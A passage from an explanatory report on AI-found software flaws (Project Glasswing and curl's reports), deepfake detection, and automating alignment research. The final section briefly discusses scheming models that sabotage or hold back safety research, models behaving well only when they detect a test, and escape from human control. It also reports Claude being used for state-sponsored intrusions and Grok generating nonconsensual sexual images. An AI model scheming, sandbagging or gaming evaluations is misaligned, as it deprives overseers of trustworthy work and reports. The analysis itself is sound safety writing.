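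The most widely quoted figure from the final is the cost per successful task, about $152. DARPA staff compared this with the much higher cost of a person's time. But a successful task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw was real, or an assessment of somebody else's report, so $152 isn't the cost of a repair. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That overstates the cost for a single user, because seven teams were working on the same flaws. Neither figure includes the salaries of the systems' developers.

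A repair that costs a few thousand dollars would still be cheap for a bank or a power company. But the competition mainly tested finding, confirming and patching flaws. Teams didn't have to persuade busy volunteers to accept their patches, and nobody had to install them.

### Project Glasswing

By early 2026, a general-purpose AI model could find software flaws well without a specially built system around it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic reported the result the day it released the model, so attackers could get the same tool as everyone else.

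On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft would use it to secure their own products, as would more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

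Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. On 22 May it published a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and a public dashboard, which then listed 1,596 flaws "disclosed" to maintainers and 97 patched. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that "disclosed" meant reported privately, so the public still couldn't see most of these flaws.

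Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, and developers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes details. Some maintainers release patches without announcing them, and Anthropic could miss those. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The company put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but an average taken that early includes only flaws that had already been patched, so the true figure is probably longer.

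### What the counts include

By November the totals had grown considerably, and two very different numbers of repairs were in circulation.

| Count | 22 May | 2 November | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone checked it |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Confirmed flaws, plus unchecked ones sent directly |
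| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 629 | Every patch Anthropic knows about |
| Fixed, in the public ledger | 27 | 217 | Entries marked as fixed in a list that outsiders can inspect |

The smallest count of fixes comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, about 0.6% of the 37,966 candidates. Some press percentages are wrong. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the share at less than 0.5%. It also describes 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13% of the ledger's 5,276 valid entries, but they are 92% of those entries and 13% of all candidates.

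The 0.6% in the headlines is a poor measure of how well maintainers are coping, because they can't repair flaws nobody has reported to them. By November, they had patched about 12% of the flaws that had been reported to them, up from 6% in May, according to the dashboard. That is still low, but it is about twenty times the headline figure.

The ledger also seems to undercount repairs. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, which could explain some of the difference between 217 and 629 but can't easily explain all of it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found that the dashboard already listed 421 patches in early September, when the ledger showed 202. By 2 November, more than 45 days later, the ledger had gained only 15. Garrity suspects that Anthropic isn't reviewing the ledger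 carefully enough. His own search of public records found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and developers usually publish such a record when a fix is ready.

VulnCheck's criticism of the ledger's duplicates is less convincing. Anthropic had marked about 1,650 entries as duplicates by November, and Garrity takes this as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. If someone else had already reported the flaw, Anthropic would mark the entry as withdrawn, and there were 419 withdrawals for all reasons.

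Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94% of them to be real. That figure includes flaws that somebody already knew about and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix. Claude also overrates the severity of its findings. Garrity found that, of those that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

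The backlog is the bigger problem. Judging by the ledger, the number of candidate flaws rose by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the number reported to maintainers rose by about 2,800. The models were finding possible flaws about four times as fast as people were passing them on. In June, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that reporting the backlog would take 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. The pace of reporting has roughly doubled since then, but the rate of new findings has also doubled, if not more.

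### The 129,000 flaws nobody can see

These figures cover only Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. CNA reported in October that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic's scans added 5,500 between April and October, so the public figures cover only about 4% of the combined total. More than 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the real number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered the survey behind the figure.

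The survey figure counts flaws that partners have verified but not necessarily repaired. The partners have probably repaired a great many, because a company that finds a flaw in its own product doesn't have to report it to someone else and wait. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using a different Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, according to the May progress report. If partners have repaired even a tenth of the 129,000, that would be about 20 times the number of patches on the dashboard.

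Most of those repairs would never appear in a public list. A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix a flaw without its customers noticing, and it has little reason to publicize it. Many partners also asked for confidentiality agreements at first, though Anthropic later loosened them so partners could share more, according to Tech Brew.

Outsiders therefore can't check this very large number. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security expert, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that something about the data looked wrong and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also disputes that Mythos is better at this work than other models.

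Anthropic has an interest in a high count because it sells Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* points out that the company therefore profits from protection against the kind of model it warns about. VulnCheck's customers pay it to tell them which flaws matter, so it benefits if raw counts from AI companies look unreliable. The dashboard's figure of 629 patches is probably the most useful of the disputed numbers for open-source software. There is no good public estimate of repairs to private code.

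### What it is like to receive the reports

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that moves data across the internet. It has more than twenty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. At the start of 2026, Stenberg was still complaining about worthless AI-written bug reports, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. The reports then got much better, which created a different problem, because a maintainer can't dismiss a report that might be right. According to the Atlantic Council, Stenberg says curl now gets twice as many security reports as a year earlier.

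In May someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" flaws. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing. But other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 corrections in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos had fewer flaws left to find. Stenberg also thinks that projects that haven't used such tools will probably find a huge number of problems once they do.

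Curl later joined OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic launched on 8 October so that maintainers could request scans and check the results themselves. On 5 November it sent 45 claimed flaws in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
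| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the very flaw it described.

The reports were impressive for finding bugs, since 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing. They were much less useful for finding security flaws, because the curl team had to read nine long reports for each one it confirmed. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw, which somewhat reduced the number confirmed. Some of the accompanying patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Stenberg may withdraw curl from the service if the findings stay this trivial.

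Curl is unusual because it has been heavily tested and has a full-time lead developer. A neglected project would probably have more serious flaws and fewer people to read the reports. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, partly because some maintainers asked for everything at once. This shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to maintainers, who are often unpaid.

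### After the patch

When curl's developers release a patch, it still has to reach those twenty billion installations. A phone may get it in a routine update within weeks. A car or television needs its manufacturer to build the new version of curl into the product's software and send it out, and some manufacturers stop doing that after a few years. Anthropic counts a patch once a maintainer has released it, regardless of how many people have installed it.

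Many organisations are slow to patch software flaws even when the danger is plain. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline in Infosecurity Magazine. A hospital or factory may delay an update to test whether it breaks other software, or because some machines can't restart without stopping work.

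AI could help here by testing updates faster, or by working out which of a company's thousands of computers need one. It could also catch mistakes before developers release a program, so that users don't need an update to fix them later. Curl's developers already have AI tools review proposed changes, and Stenberg says the tools regularly catch problems that people would have merged into the program. Catching mistakes before release may be AI's most valuable use in software security, but it doesn't fix old code already in use.

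### Giving defenders the tools first

An AI company can choose who gets its best model first, though it has little control over how quickly a hospital installs updates. Project Glasswing is an example of differential access, in which defenders get fuller use of a capability than attackers do. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project from more than 15 countries, many of them in energy, water and health care. In August it began offering the security abilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, through other companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

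On 6 October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and established researchers | Analysing malicious software and responding to attacks |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and payments between banks, with the fewest restrictions |

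OpenAI also uses tiers, but within a model it sells to the public. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI said it would give the full abilities only to a small group of testers. This lets ordinary customers use the model for everything else, but it also lets anyone try to get around the filter that blocks the dangerous ability, whereas an attacker needed a partner's access to send Mythos Preview any request at all.

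Tight control of access also hinders defenders. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview, waited for weeks, and eventually had to let someone else run the scan. Vetting also favours well-known organisations with lawyers, while some of the world's most widely used code depends on one or two volunteers.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start only until attackers can run a similar model themselves. Open-weight models are the most important case, because their developers can't block requests or cut off a user. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview from 7 April, anyone with enough computing power could have had a similar model between early August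 and early November.

Anthropic expected a slightly longer head start. The Decoder reported in June that the company thought rivals might release comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Both estimates are imprecise, because a test score doesn't show that a model can carry out a real attack, and a government with its own AI researchers may not need to wait for a public model. The head start was close to zero for easier flaws, since the public could already use Opus 4.6 in February.

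We can compare the 4 to 7 months with the time a repair takes. Suppose a maintainer needs half a month to write and test a patch, and users then need three months to install it.

| Months | Reported at once | After six months in a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for someone to check and report it | 0 | 6 |
| Writing and testing the patch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installing it | 3 | 3 |
| Total rollout time | 3.5 | 9.5 |
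| Protection lag with a 7-month head start | −3.5 | 2.5 |
| Protection lag with a 4-month head start | −0.5 | 5.5 |

On these numbers, a flaw reported at once is safe before attackers get the tool, though only by two weeks in the worse case, while a flaw that waits six months in the queue is not. On 2 November, nearly seven months after the launch, roughly 28,000 of Anthropic's candidates were still waiting to be checked or sent on. Many will turn out to be trivial, as many did at curl. Flaws in a partner's own product are probably closer to the first column, especially if the product updates itself.

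Attackers with tools like those defenders use can probably find these flaws without Anthropic's list. Defenders working independently, with different tools, often find the same ones. The security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. By September the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived.

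### Attacks so far

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work of trying to break into about thirty organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases. The attacks show that AI can save attackers labour, but they are weak evidence about newly discovered flaws because the group relied largely on ordinary hacking tools.

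The evidence on newly discovered flaws is more reassuring so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which made up about 0.5% of all flaws published in 2026 up to early November. Defenders may have patched the dangerous ones in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers in the first place. VulnCheck's count can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't include flaws that attackers found themselves and have used undetected, and victims rarely learn whether an attacker had help from AI.

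One of the two exploited flaws was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. It let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Ghost's developers had fixed it by June 2026, but the fix protects only sites whose owners have installed it.

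## Synthetic media: making fakes and detecting them

Unlike an installed software patch, a program that detects fake videos can stop working when a new video generator comes out. People have been able to make face-swapped videos at home since about the start of 2018, and almost nine years later no technical protection against them is in wide use. Detection also matters less than many researchers expected, because some of the worst harm happens even when everyone knows the picture is fake.

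### From face swaps to whole videos

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) traces deepfakes to late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. The term now means any realistic picture, recording or video made or altered with AI, usually to show a real person doing something they never did.

The early programs learned to compress pictures of two people's faces into a short code for expression and pose, and to rebuild each face from that code. To swap faces, the program compressed the first person's face in each frame, rebuilt it as the second person's, and pasted the result into the frame.

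| Year | Making fakes | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Face swaps appear on Reddit, and a free app follows | |
| 2019 | | Virginia, Texas and California pass laws against some deepfakes |
| 2020 | | The Deepfake Detection Challenge ends |
| 2022 | Free image generators spread | Technology and media companies publish a standard for signed files |
| 2023 | Cheap voice cloning goes on sale online | First camera using the standard; Google's invisible watermark |
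| 2024 | OpenAI and Google show realistic video generators | The European Union adopts its AI Act |
| 2025 | Video generators add matching sound | A US law makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent |
| 2026 | | EU labelling duties and a ban on tools for making intimate deepfakes |

The idea of signing photographs is older than face swapping. In 1993 the engineer Gary Friedman proposed a camera that would digitally sign each picture when it was taken, and in the 2000s Canon and Nikon sold cameras that did this. Protection therefore came before convincing face swaps on the first two of the four dates, "shown to be possible" and "demonstrated". It arguably also came first as a usable tool, but a Russian software company had broken both makers' systems by 2011. Photographers had no sound replacement when the free face-swapping app appeared in January 2018, and the first camera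 to use the new standard didn't arrive until October 2023. Fakes also came into wide use before signing did.

Researchers held their first contest for detecting artificial speech in 2015, about eight years before cheap voice cloning went on sale. But such contests produce research programs, and a family that gets a call from a cloned voice needs a detector that runs on the phone.

### Why detectors fail on new generators

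To train a detector, researchers collect videos they know to be real or fake. A neural network gives each video a score, and a training program adjusts the network after its mistakes so that fakes tend to score higher than real videos. The user then picks a threshold, and the detector flags any video that scores above it.

Nobody tells the network what to look for, so it uses whatever separates the real examples from the fakes. With face swaps, that might be a faint seam around the pasted face. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes other clues, such as the regular patterns that many image generators leave when they enlarge a small picture. Sometimes the clue is accidental, for example if the researchers compressed their fakes differently from their real videos. A video whose whole scene is generated has no seam, so a detector that relies on seams may score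 it as real.

The Deepfake Detection Challenge was an early sign that detectors are less accurate on unfamiliar videos. Facebook and its partners paid more than 3,000 actors to appear in videos, made over 100,000 clips and offered $1 million in prizes. The best entry on the public test was right about 83% of the time. On a hidden test that included unfamiliar videos from the internet, the winner was right only about 65% of the time.

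Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, ran a similar test on current generators. They took 271 real five-second clips of one person speaking, had an AI model describe each scene, and used seven video generators to make 2,420 matching fakes. They then ran the silent clips through nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real video, so guessing gives 50%. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an earlier set of face swaps and talking faces, but between 44% and 70% on the new fakes. One detector scored only 13.6% on videos from Grok Imagine, which means it gave the real video the higher score about six times in seven.

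Shykula and colleagues also retrained the best detector on fakes from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo, and tested it on different scenes:

| Source of the fakes | Score with the 2019 training data | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 66.5% | 96.8% |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.6% | 95.6% |
| Kling 3.0 | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a real frame | 86.5% | 67.0% |

Much of the failure therefore came from old training data, and newer data can quickly fix some of it. But the gains were hard to predict, since retraining on LTX's fakes instead lowered the average score across all the generators.

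People also struggled to spot the fakes. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% near chance, which is a little harsh, because the volunteers called only 24% of the real videos fake, so they could tell some difference. They did no better than chance on the videos LTX generated from a real starting frame, calling 25% of those fake, about the same rate as for real videos.

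DF26 didn't test commercial detectors, which companies can keep retraining. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 of them on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The best were right on 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help decide which unclear recordings were fake.

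Videos also change as people share them. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested AI models trained specifically to spot generated video. On average, the models caught 46% of fake crisis videos when given the original files, but only 1.4% after simulated sharing on social media.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's accuracy also depends on the share of fakes in the test. In VendorBench-100, 79 of the 100 images are fake, so a program that called everything fake would be right 79% of the time. The same program would be wrong about most items on a social network, where most are real.

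Suppose a much better detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items. A platform runs it on 10,000 uploads, of which 1% are fake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. If the platform deleted everything the detector flagged, it would remove more than five real items for each fake. Catching every fake would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%. To make half of the alarms correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

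The same detector would be far more useful to a fact-checker who examines only suspicious videos. If half of those are fake, about 95% of the videos it flags will be fake. A platform could get a similar benefit by using the detector to choose which uploads to send to human reviewers, if it can pay enough of them.

### Signatures and watermarks

Signing avoids the guesswork by attaching a record to a file when someone makes it. C2PA, a standard from 2022, works for both cameras and AI generators. A camera computes a short fingerprint of the picture, adds details such as the time, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature, and if even one pixel has changed, the picture no longer matches the fingerprint. Editing software can add its own signed entry listing its changes.

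A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the key's owner signed it, but not that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake.

An invisible watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in the pixels or sound. Google's version, SynthID, can survive some cropping and compression, which often destroy a signed record. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool made or altered the file, so watermarks could help where detectors do badly. In DF26, Shykula and colleagues tested only visual detection, and the detectors missed many Veo clips. Google says it puts SynthID in videos from Veo, so checking for it might have identified many of those clips. The check wouldn't work on videos from companies that use a different watermark or none, and someone running an open-weight model can usually switch the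 watermark off.

Both methods need several companies to cooperate. If a photographer's camera signs a picture but a social network strips the record when it shrinks the file, readers see an ordinary unsigned photograph. A watermark helps readers only if the AI developer adds it and the platform looks for it and shows the result. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that neither method does anything about the unmarked fakes already in circulation.

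Partial adoption may even mislead people. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warns that viewers who get used to labels on AI content may start to trust whatever has no label. For now, viewers can conclude almost nothing from a missing signature or watermark.

### Europe's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose them, though the duty is lighter for obvious satire, fiction and art (Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article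 50*).

A voluntary code describes how to comply. Its first draft combined visible labels with watermarks and data attached to the file, on the grounds that no single technique would be enough, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Draft Code Of Practice On AI Labelling And Transparency*. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Of the six companies behind the seven generators in DF26, only Google had signed. The law still binds the other five if they offer their systems in the EU. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that companies outside the code must prove compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny.

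Since September 2025, China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content, and it makes platforms check uploads for them. It is too early to know how much content will carry a mark that works. The rules don't require camera makers to digitally sign real photographs.

### Elections, fraud and sexual images

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that a fake video of a politician would change a result. Raza found no documented case of this, although the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the EU all held elections that year. Fakes did circulate, but journalists and ordinary users exposed most of them without detectors.

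The lack of a documented case is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects that nobody can measure, and it applies only to video. In Slovakia, a fake audio recording of the party leader Michal Šimečka spread just before the 2023 election, when the media had to stay silent, and we can't tell how many votes it changed. The 2024 elections also came before the generators in DF26, so they're weak evidence about today's videos. People can also dismiss real evidence by claiming it is a deepfake. The collection of political deepfakes that Lin and colleagues studied includes authentic pictures that someone had called fake.

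Fraud has done clearer damage. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. Scammers also clone people's voices and call their relatives, pretending to need money urgently. Raza reports that losses run into the billions of dollars, though the official figures don't cleanly separate AI fraud from older kinds. A detector would have to warn the victim within seconds over a poor phone line, and none of the 389 detection papers that Raza classified by threat dealt mainly with live fakes. People can protect themselves without a detector by hanging up and calling back on a known number, but they have to remember to do it.

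Sexual images were the first use of deepfakes and have probably harmed the most people. In South Korea, fake sexual images affected more than 500 schools and thousands of victims in 2024, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Better searching may explain some of this 265-fold increase, but probably not all of it.

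Of Raza's 389 papers, 276 dealt mainly with videos of public figures and one with intimate images that people make of those they know. One reason for the lack of research on intimate images is that researchers can't legally share them freely and can't collect child abuse material at all. But even a perfect detector wouldn't do much for a girl whose classmates already know the picture is fake. She needs someone to stop them making it or to take it down quickly. Since May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

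Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or any child sexual abuse material. Companies that offer image and video editing must also filter out prohibited requests, according to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban followed an outcry over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which had helped users make millions of nonconsensual sexual images, some of minors (Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)).

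On the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed anyone to enforce the law.

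## AI research: automating safety work and automating capability work

AI systems have begun to do research, which could bring forward many protections, such as better video detectors, software patches and vaccines. It could also bring dangers forward, because AI companies are keen to automate capability research, the work that makes AI models better at tasks. Researchers in safety look for ways to keep those models doing what people intend, and much of their work is called alignment research.

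The order matters more here than in other fields because it also affects how far later protections lag behind the dangers they address. Suppose companies are a year away from a new kind of model, and a safety team also needs a year to work out how to test it. If automation triples the speed of capability research but doesn't help the safety team, the model arrives after four months and the test arrives eight months later. If automation triples the speed of both, the model and the test are both ready after four months.

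### Two feedback loops and a window

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, calls the strategy of using AI to make AI safer "AI for AI safety". Carlsmith is responding to two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better models speed up research that produces still better models. In the safety loop, better models help people understand and control AI, so people can safely use the next models for the same purpose. Carlsmith worries most about the capability loop taking off while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few.

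The strategy needs a window in which models are capable enough to greatly speed up safety work but not yet capable enough to escape human control. Carlsmith calls this the sweet spot. There is a decent argument that it will exist. A model that could take control from people could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, so somebody will probably have a model that could do the research before anybody loses control of one. But they may not be able to get good research out of it, or may not have enough time to use the results.

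Automated capability research would shorten the window. Suppose the window opens when models can handle 40-hour tasks and closes when they can handle 640-hour tasks, which is four doublings later. If task length doubles every four months, the window lasts 16 months. If automation cuts the doubling time to two months, it lasts eight. People can keep the window open longer with better monitoring and containment, which would let them use more capable models safely. They can also slow capability research, and Carlsmith thinks this restraint stays extremely important even if the strategy works.

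Carlsmith's near-term goal is an AI that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, Carlsmith calls it an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". Building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, since anyone who could build a safe superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP, and it would help with everything that comes afterwards. Capability researchers already assume a similar route, and hardly anyone expects people to design a superintelligence by hand.

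Some critics doubt that safety research has a feedback loop like the one in capability research. They argue that a more capable model is automatically better at capability research and earns its developer money, while a safer model isn't automatically better at safety research. They also see no reason to think that models help more with safety than with capability, or that there is less safety work to do. They seem right that the capability loop takes less deliberate effort to sustain. Automating safety work could still be a viable strategy if somebody makes the extra effort that the safety loop needs, but it can't rely on that loop to start by itself.

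Scheming could cut short the period in which developers can safely use AI for safety research. A scheming model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals, so it might sabotage the safety research it produces or hold back its best work. Its developers would then have a model capable of doing the research but no safe way to use it.

### The safety tax

Even a successful research programme would leave developers with the cost of applying its results. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies long-term risks, calls the extra cost of building a system safely the safety tax, and treats it as something that changes as AI becomes more capable. At any level of capability,

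safety tax = (cost of the safe system − cost of the unsafe one) / cost of the unsafe one

If a company could build a system for $1 billion without safeguards and $1.1 billion with them, the tax is 10%. The tax also includes delay and lost performance.

The alignment tax, meaning the extra work and lost performance involved in making a model safe, can be close to zero or even negative. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it somewhat safer and also turns it into something people will pay for. The tax could rise steeply once models can recognise a safety test and behave well only during it, because developers would need new ways to check them. It could fall again if somebody found a method that worked for all later models.

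A steep rise over a narrow range of capability would be the hardest to deal with. Developers might cross that range in a few months, so most of the research would have to be done beforehand. A company three months ahead of its closest rival can delay two months for safety, but not six, without losing its lead.

Automated safety research would lower some parts of the safety tax more than others. Once someone discovers a training method, every developer can use it. But monitoring a model uses computing power for as long as the model runs, no matter how quickly AI developed the technique.

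### What keeping pace requires

A simple model shows how the two speed-ups interact. It is purely illustrative, because nobody can count safety problems in standard units. Safety research keeps pace only if

S × a ≥ C × b

where S is the number of safety problems that people would solve in a year without AI, C is the number of new ones that capability research would create in that year, and a and b are the AI speed-ups of safety research and capability research respectively.

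In this example, S = 12 and C = 10. For a realistic value of b, we can use an estimate from *My picture of the present in AI*, which appeared shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Engineering is only part of research, so 1.6 may be too high for research as a whole.

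| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of safety research | Problems created in a year | Problems solved in a year | Change in the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 16 | 19.2 | −3.2 |
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 16 | 14.4 | +1.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 60 | 48 | +12 |

Safety research started with a small advantage, so to keep up it needs at least 10/12, or about 83%, of the capability speed-up. That means a speed-up of 1.33 times when capability research runs 1.6 times as fast, and 5 times when it runs six times as fast. In the last row, AI has made safety research four times as productive. The researchers would see that as a major success, but they still fall behind by 12 problems a year.

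The model does not account for differences between problems. One unsolved problem could be worse than the other eleven together, and later problems may be harder than earlier ones. The model also counts a problem as solved when researchers find a solution, although developers still have to implement it.

### Whether safety work is harder to check

Many people expect AI to speed up safety research less than capability research because safety research is harder to evaluate. People can train an AI on work they can score, and they can notice when that work goes wrong. If they can't judge the work, they may reward the AI for work that only sounds convincing.

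Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it, and both kinds of AI research turn up in every category:

| How people judge the work | Example from capability research | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| A number improves | Predicting text more accurately | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Experts interpret experiments | Finding out why a training method works | Finding out what happens inside a model when it lies |
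| People think and argue about it | Choosing an overall plan for building more capable AI | Deciding whether a plan would keep a superintelligence under control |

The claim that safety research is harder to check than capability research is too broad. Much safety research consists of experiments, and people have a good record of judging experiments in physics and biology. Difficulties with checking also slow capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them. Carlsmith warns that the solutions could still come too late, after automated capability research has used up most of the available time.

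The claim is most persuasive for the research in the last row. Philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries without settling them, and nobody can try out a plan for controlling superintelligence before relying on it. Carlsmith expects that reaching safe superintelligence will require some research of this kind, though building an alignment MVP may not require much.

Even a small amount could hold back the whole field. If people still do a fraction h of the work at the old speed, and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

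1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose k is 10 for both kinds of research, but people still have to do 20% of safety research and only 5% of capability research. Safety research becomes 3.6 times as fast and capability research 6.9 times as fast. In the earlier example, safety research would need to become about 5.7 times as fast to keep pace, so it would fall well short. Making the AI faster wouldn't fix this, because even if the automated part took no time, safety research could become at most five times as fast and capability research at most twenty times as fast.

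There are two reasons to be more hopeful than that calculation suggests. First, automated experiments might reduce the 20%, for example by testing ways for people to judge arguments with AI help. Second, capability research often has to wait for computing power, because researchers must try their ideas in large training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that this limit may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Many safety experiments are small enough to run on a single chip, so some safety work could speed up more than capability work.

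### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

By 2026 AI could do some of this research with little help, at least where progress could be measured by a score. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias in other models. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) reported on Claude's work on the less well-defined problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor.

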